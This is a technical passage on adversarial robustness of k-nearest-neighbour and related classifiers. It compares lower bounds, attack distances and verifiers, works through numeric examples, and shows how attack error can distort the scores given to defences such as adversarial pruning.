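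The bound can also be far below the radius with two classes. Suppose the input is 0, the A points are −1, 0 and 1, and the B points are −5, 5 and 20. For 3-NN, D is 2.5 for both −5 and 5, so the bound is 2.5. But moving towards one of those points means moving away from the other. The label changes only when 5 and 20 are both among the three nearest points, which first happens at 10. The radius is four times the bound because the bound is calculated from each B point separately, without accounting for whether one move can bring h of them close enough.

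### The gap between the bound and the attacks

Wang and colleagues measured both sides on 100 correctly classified images of the digits 0 and 8. These are the average l2 distances:

| k | Lower bound | QP-greedy | Straight line towards a group | QP-greedy divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 1.55 |
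| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 1.73 |

The paper calls both the lower bounds and QP-greedy's upper bounds tight. That is fair for k = 1, where the average radius is between 2.27 and 2.49, but for k = 9 it is between 2.18 and 3.79, and the bounds differ by a factor of 1.7. The upper bounds alone suggest that 9-NN is 52% more robust than 1-NN, but the lower bound falls slightly as k grows, so the table does not show whether robustness rises or falls with k.

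The table also doesn't show whether the lower bound or the attack is further from the exact value. For k = 1, it is probably the lower bound. On the full MNIST data, where the exact value is known, the bisector bound was 8% too low and QP-1, which works like QP-greedy for k = 1, was 2.6% too high. For larger k, both may get worse, because the lower bound ignores whether a growing number of B points can be near at the same time, and QP-greedy has more groups to choose from and tries few of them. In the 2021 experiments of Sitawarin and colleagues, QP-greedy's average distances for 3-NN were 4% to 94% longer than GeoAdEx's, depending on the dataset, so on those data at least part of any gap would have come from the attack.

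Sitawarin and colleagues also state that no earlier approach to adversarial examples for k-NN gave both an upper and a lower bound. They overlook the results above, which come from a paper they cite and compare against. Their experiments for k above 1 used the approximate version of GeoAdEx, so GeoAdEx's own lower bound does not apply to them. Wang and colleagues' bound depends only on the training points and the input, so anyone could compute it alongside GeoAdEx's distances, but no published comparison appears to include both.

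### Cheaper bounds and fixed budgets

Some lower bounds need only the distances from the input to the training points. For 1-NN, Hagai and Weiss use the simplest one, which is half the gap between the distance to the nearest point of another class and the distance to the nearest point of the input's own class. For larger k, *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* gives half the gap between the distances to the kth and (k + 1)th nearest points, because the set of k nearest points cannot change until the input has moved that far. In the line example, the third nearest training point is 1.5 away and the fourth is 4 away, so the bound is 1.25.

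This condition is stricter than necessary, since the set of neighbours can change without changing the vote. With two classes and an odd k, the label is A exactly when the hth nearest A point is closer than the hth nearest B point. Half the difference between those two distances is therefore also a lower bound. In the line example it is (4.5 − 0.5)/2 = 2, which is better than 1.25 but below the 2.5 from the bisectors. The bisector bound is always at least as good. If a is at distance d_a from the input and b is at distance d_b, the two points are at most d_a + d_b apart, so C(a, b) is at least (d_b − d_a)/2.

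If the learned distance varies across the input space, the margin has to be scaled down by a constant κ, which bounds how fast distances can change as the input moves. The formula for κ in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* gives more than 1,200 with the paper's experimental settings. A gap of 1 between two distances then guarantees that the label stays the same only if the input moves by less than 0.0005, which is of little practical use.

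Bounds can also be converted from one norm to another, as Hagai and Weiss show for their margin. An l2 lower bound also holds for the l1 norm, because the l1 length of a change is never less than its l2 length. Converting it to the l-infinity norm requires dividing by the square root of the number of features. For images with 784 pixels the divisor is 28, so the average l2 bound of 2.183 for 9-NN becomes an l-infinity bound of only 0.078 per pixel.

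A verifier based on abstract interpretation runs k-NN on ranges of feature values and tests a fixed perturbation budget instead of computing a radius. It treats one training point as certainly nearer to the input than another only if the first point's largest possible distance is less than the second's smallest.

The verifier can fail to certify a robust input. In the line example with a budget of 2.2, the input can be anywhere from −1.7 to 2.7. Its distance to the A point at 1 is at most 2.7, and its distance to the B point at 5 is at least 2.3. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot rule out that the B point is nearer and the label is B. But the input is 2.7 from the A point only at the left end of its range and 2.3 from the B point only at the right end, so no single input has both distances. Tracking how both distances depend on the same feature avoids some of these errors but takes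 more computation.

A failed verification is therefore as inconclusive as a failed attack, unless the verifier is complete. The complete certifier that Ranzato and colleagues published in 2025 would return "robust" at 2.2 and "not robust" at 3, if it allowed the same changes to the input.

### Candidates that cover the space

Under some conditions, a finite search that finds no adversarial example does prove robustness. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive such a result for paraphrases. One language model, the proxy, measures how far a paraphrase has moved from the original meaning, and the attacker may move at most η by this measure. A second model turns the text into a vector and classifies it with an affine function of that vector. The result assumes that both models respond linearly to small changes in the original text.

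Let s be the fastest rate at which the classifier's score can fall per unit of budget. Suppose that every point within η − δ of the original has a candidate within δ of it. The most damaging point at distance η − δ lowers the score by s(η − δ). The candidate near that point lowers the score by at least s(η − 2δ) and is still within the budget η. If no candidate flips the label, a fall of s(η − 2δ) is too small to flip it, so no point within η − 2δ can be adversarial. If δ = εη, the search certifies a budget of η(1 − 2ε), which is 0.9 when η = 1 and δ = 0.05.

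The difficulty is the number of candidates. In q dimensions, covering a ball of radius 0.95 takes at least 19^q balls of radius 0.05, which is 361 for q = 2 and about 6 × 10^12 for q = 10. The paper's experiments with continuous changes to the text use between 32 and 128 dimensions, and even 32 would require more than 10^40 candidates.

An attacker who knows the direction in which the score falls fastest can avoid this by placing candidates only along that line. Ten candidates cover the interval from 0 to 1 finely enough for δ = 0.05. This shortcut depends even more on the linear model, because a single direction is the worst one everywhere only if the score is linear. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the distance moved, so for large budgets the certificate may not hold for the actual classifier.

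Nearest-neighbour classifiers do not meet the assumption. Their labels change abruptly at cell borders, and a small adversarial cell can lie between candidates however closely they are spaced. A cover would work if each candidate came with a lower bound proving that the label stays the same within δ of it. The certified balls would then fill the space around the input, so it could not contain an adversarial cell. An exact outward search does much the same with whole regions instead of balls, and it usually needs far fewer of them to fill the space.

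### How attack error distorts the scores of defences

Researchers often use attacks to decide whether a defence works. Yang and colleagues score a defence by dividing the average adversarial distance on the defended classifier by the average on the undefended one. A score above 1 is meant to show that the defence helps. For 3-NN and random forests, these distances come from approximate attacks.

An attack that overestimates the radius distorts the score unless it overestimates by the same percentage on both classifiers. Suppose the average radius is 0.100 without a defence and 0.120 with it, so the true score is 1.2. An attack that overestimates by 5% on the undefended classifier and by 40% on the defended one gives radii of 0.105 and 0.168. The score becomes 0.168/0.105 = 1.6, so a 20% improvement looks like a 60% improvement. Most of the apparent gain comes from the defended classifier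 being harder to search.

The error can also go in the opposite direction, as it does in the line example with adversarial pruning. This defence, proposed by Yang and colleagues, removes the fewest training points needed to leave any two points with different labels at least 2r apart, for a chosen r, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to remove. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

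With r = 0.75, two pairs in the line example are too close: 1 and 2, and 4.5 and 5. Pruning has to remove one point from each pair. If it removes 2 and 4.5, the A points are 0 and 1, and the B points are 5 and 6.4. The input 0.5 keeps the label A, and the label now changes at 3.2, halfway between 0 and 6.4. The radius rises from 2.5 to 2.7, so the defence's true score is 2.7/2.5 = 1.08. The nearby-cell attack returned 3.7 on the original data, but it now returns the exact radius, 2.7, because the points 5 and 6.4 both lie in the adversarial cell. Its score for the defence is therefore 2.7/3.7 = 0.73, which makes the defence seem to reduce robustness considerably when it actually increases it slightly.

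Something similar may happen on real data. Approximate attacks on k-NN tend to be least accurate when the classes are mixed, and pruning separates them. The attack would then overestimate the radius more on the undefended classifier, and the score would understate the benefit of pruning. This is only a conjecture for the 3-NN results of Yang and colleagues, since nobody appears to have measured the attack's error with and without pruning. For 1-NN, the separation guarantees, by the half-gap bound, that every remaining training point keeps its label under any change smaller than r. It doesn't guarantee this for new inputs, which may lie close to a border.

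To prove that a defence helps, a researcher needs a lower bound on the defended classifier's radius and an attack on the undefended classifier. If the lower bound is larger than the distance the attack finds, the defence has increased the radius, however loose either bound is, but loose bounds make this test harder to pass. If the attack's distance on the defended classifier were 1.73 times the lower bound, as in the results for 9-NN, the measured score would have to exceed 1.73 before the bounds proved any improvement. With the gap for 3-NN, it would have to exceed 1.39.

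The same pairing works for comparing two different kinds of classifier. Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network, letting the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1:

| Dataset | Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack | Error that the verifier could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
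| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

For 1-NN, the attack and the verifier are both exact, so they give the same result. For the network, the attack proves that at least 81.68% of the MNIST images are vulnerable, and the verifier could not prove any image safe, so the true figure is between 81.68% and 100%. Even the lower bound is three times the error of 1-NN, so the network is less robust at this budget no matter how weak its verifier was. The same argument holds on Fashion-MNIST, but there the lower bound exceeds the error of 1-NN by only 3.6 percentage points, and 1-NN makes more than twice as many mistakes as the network when neither is attacked.
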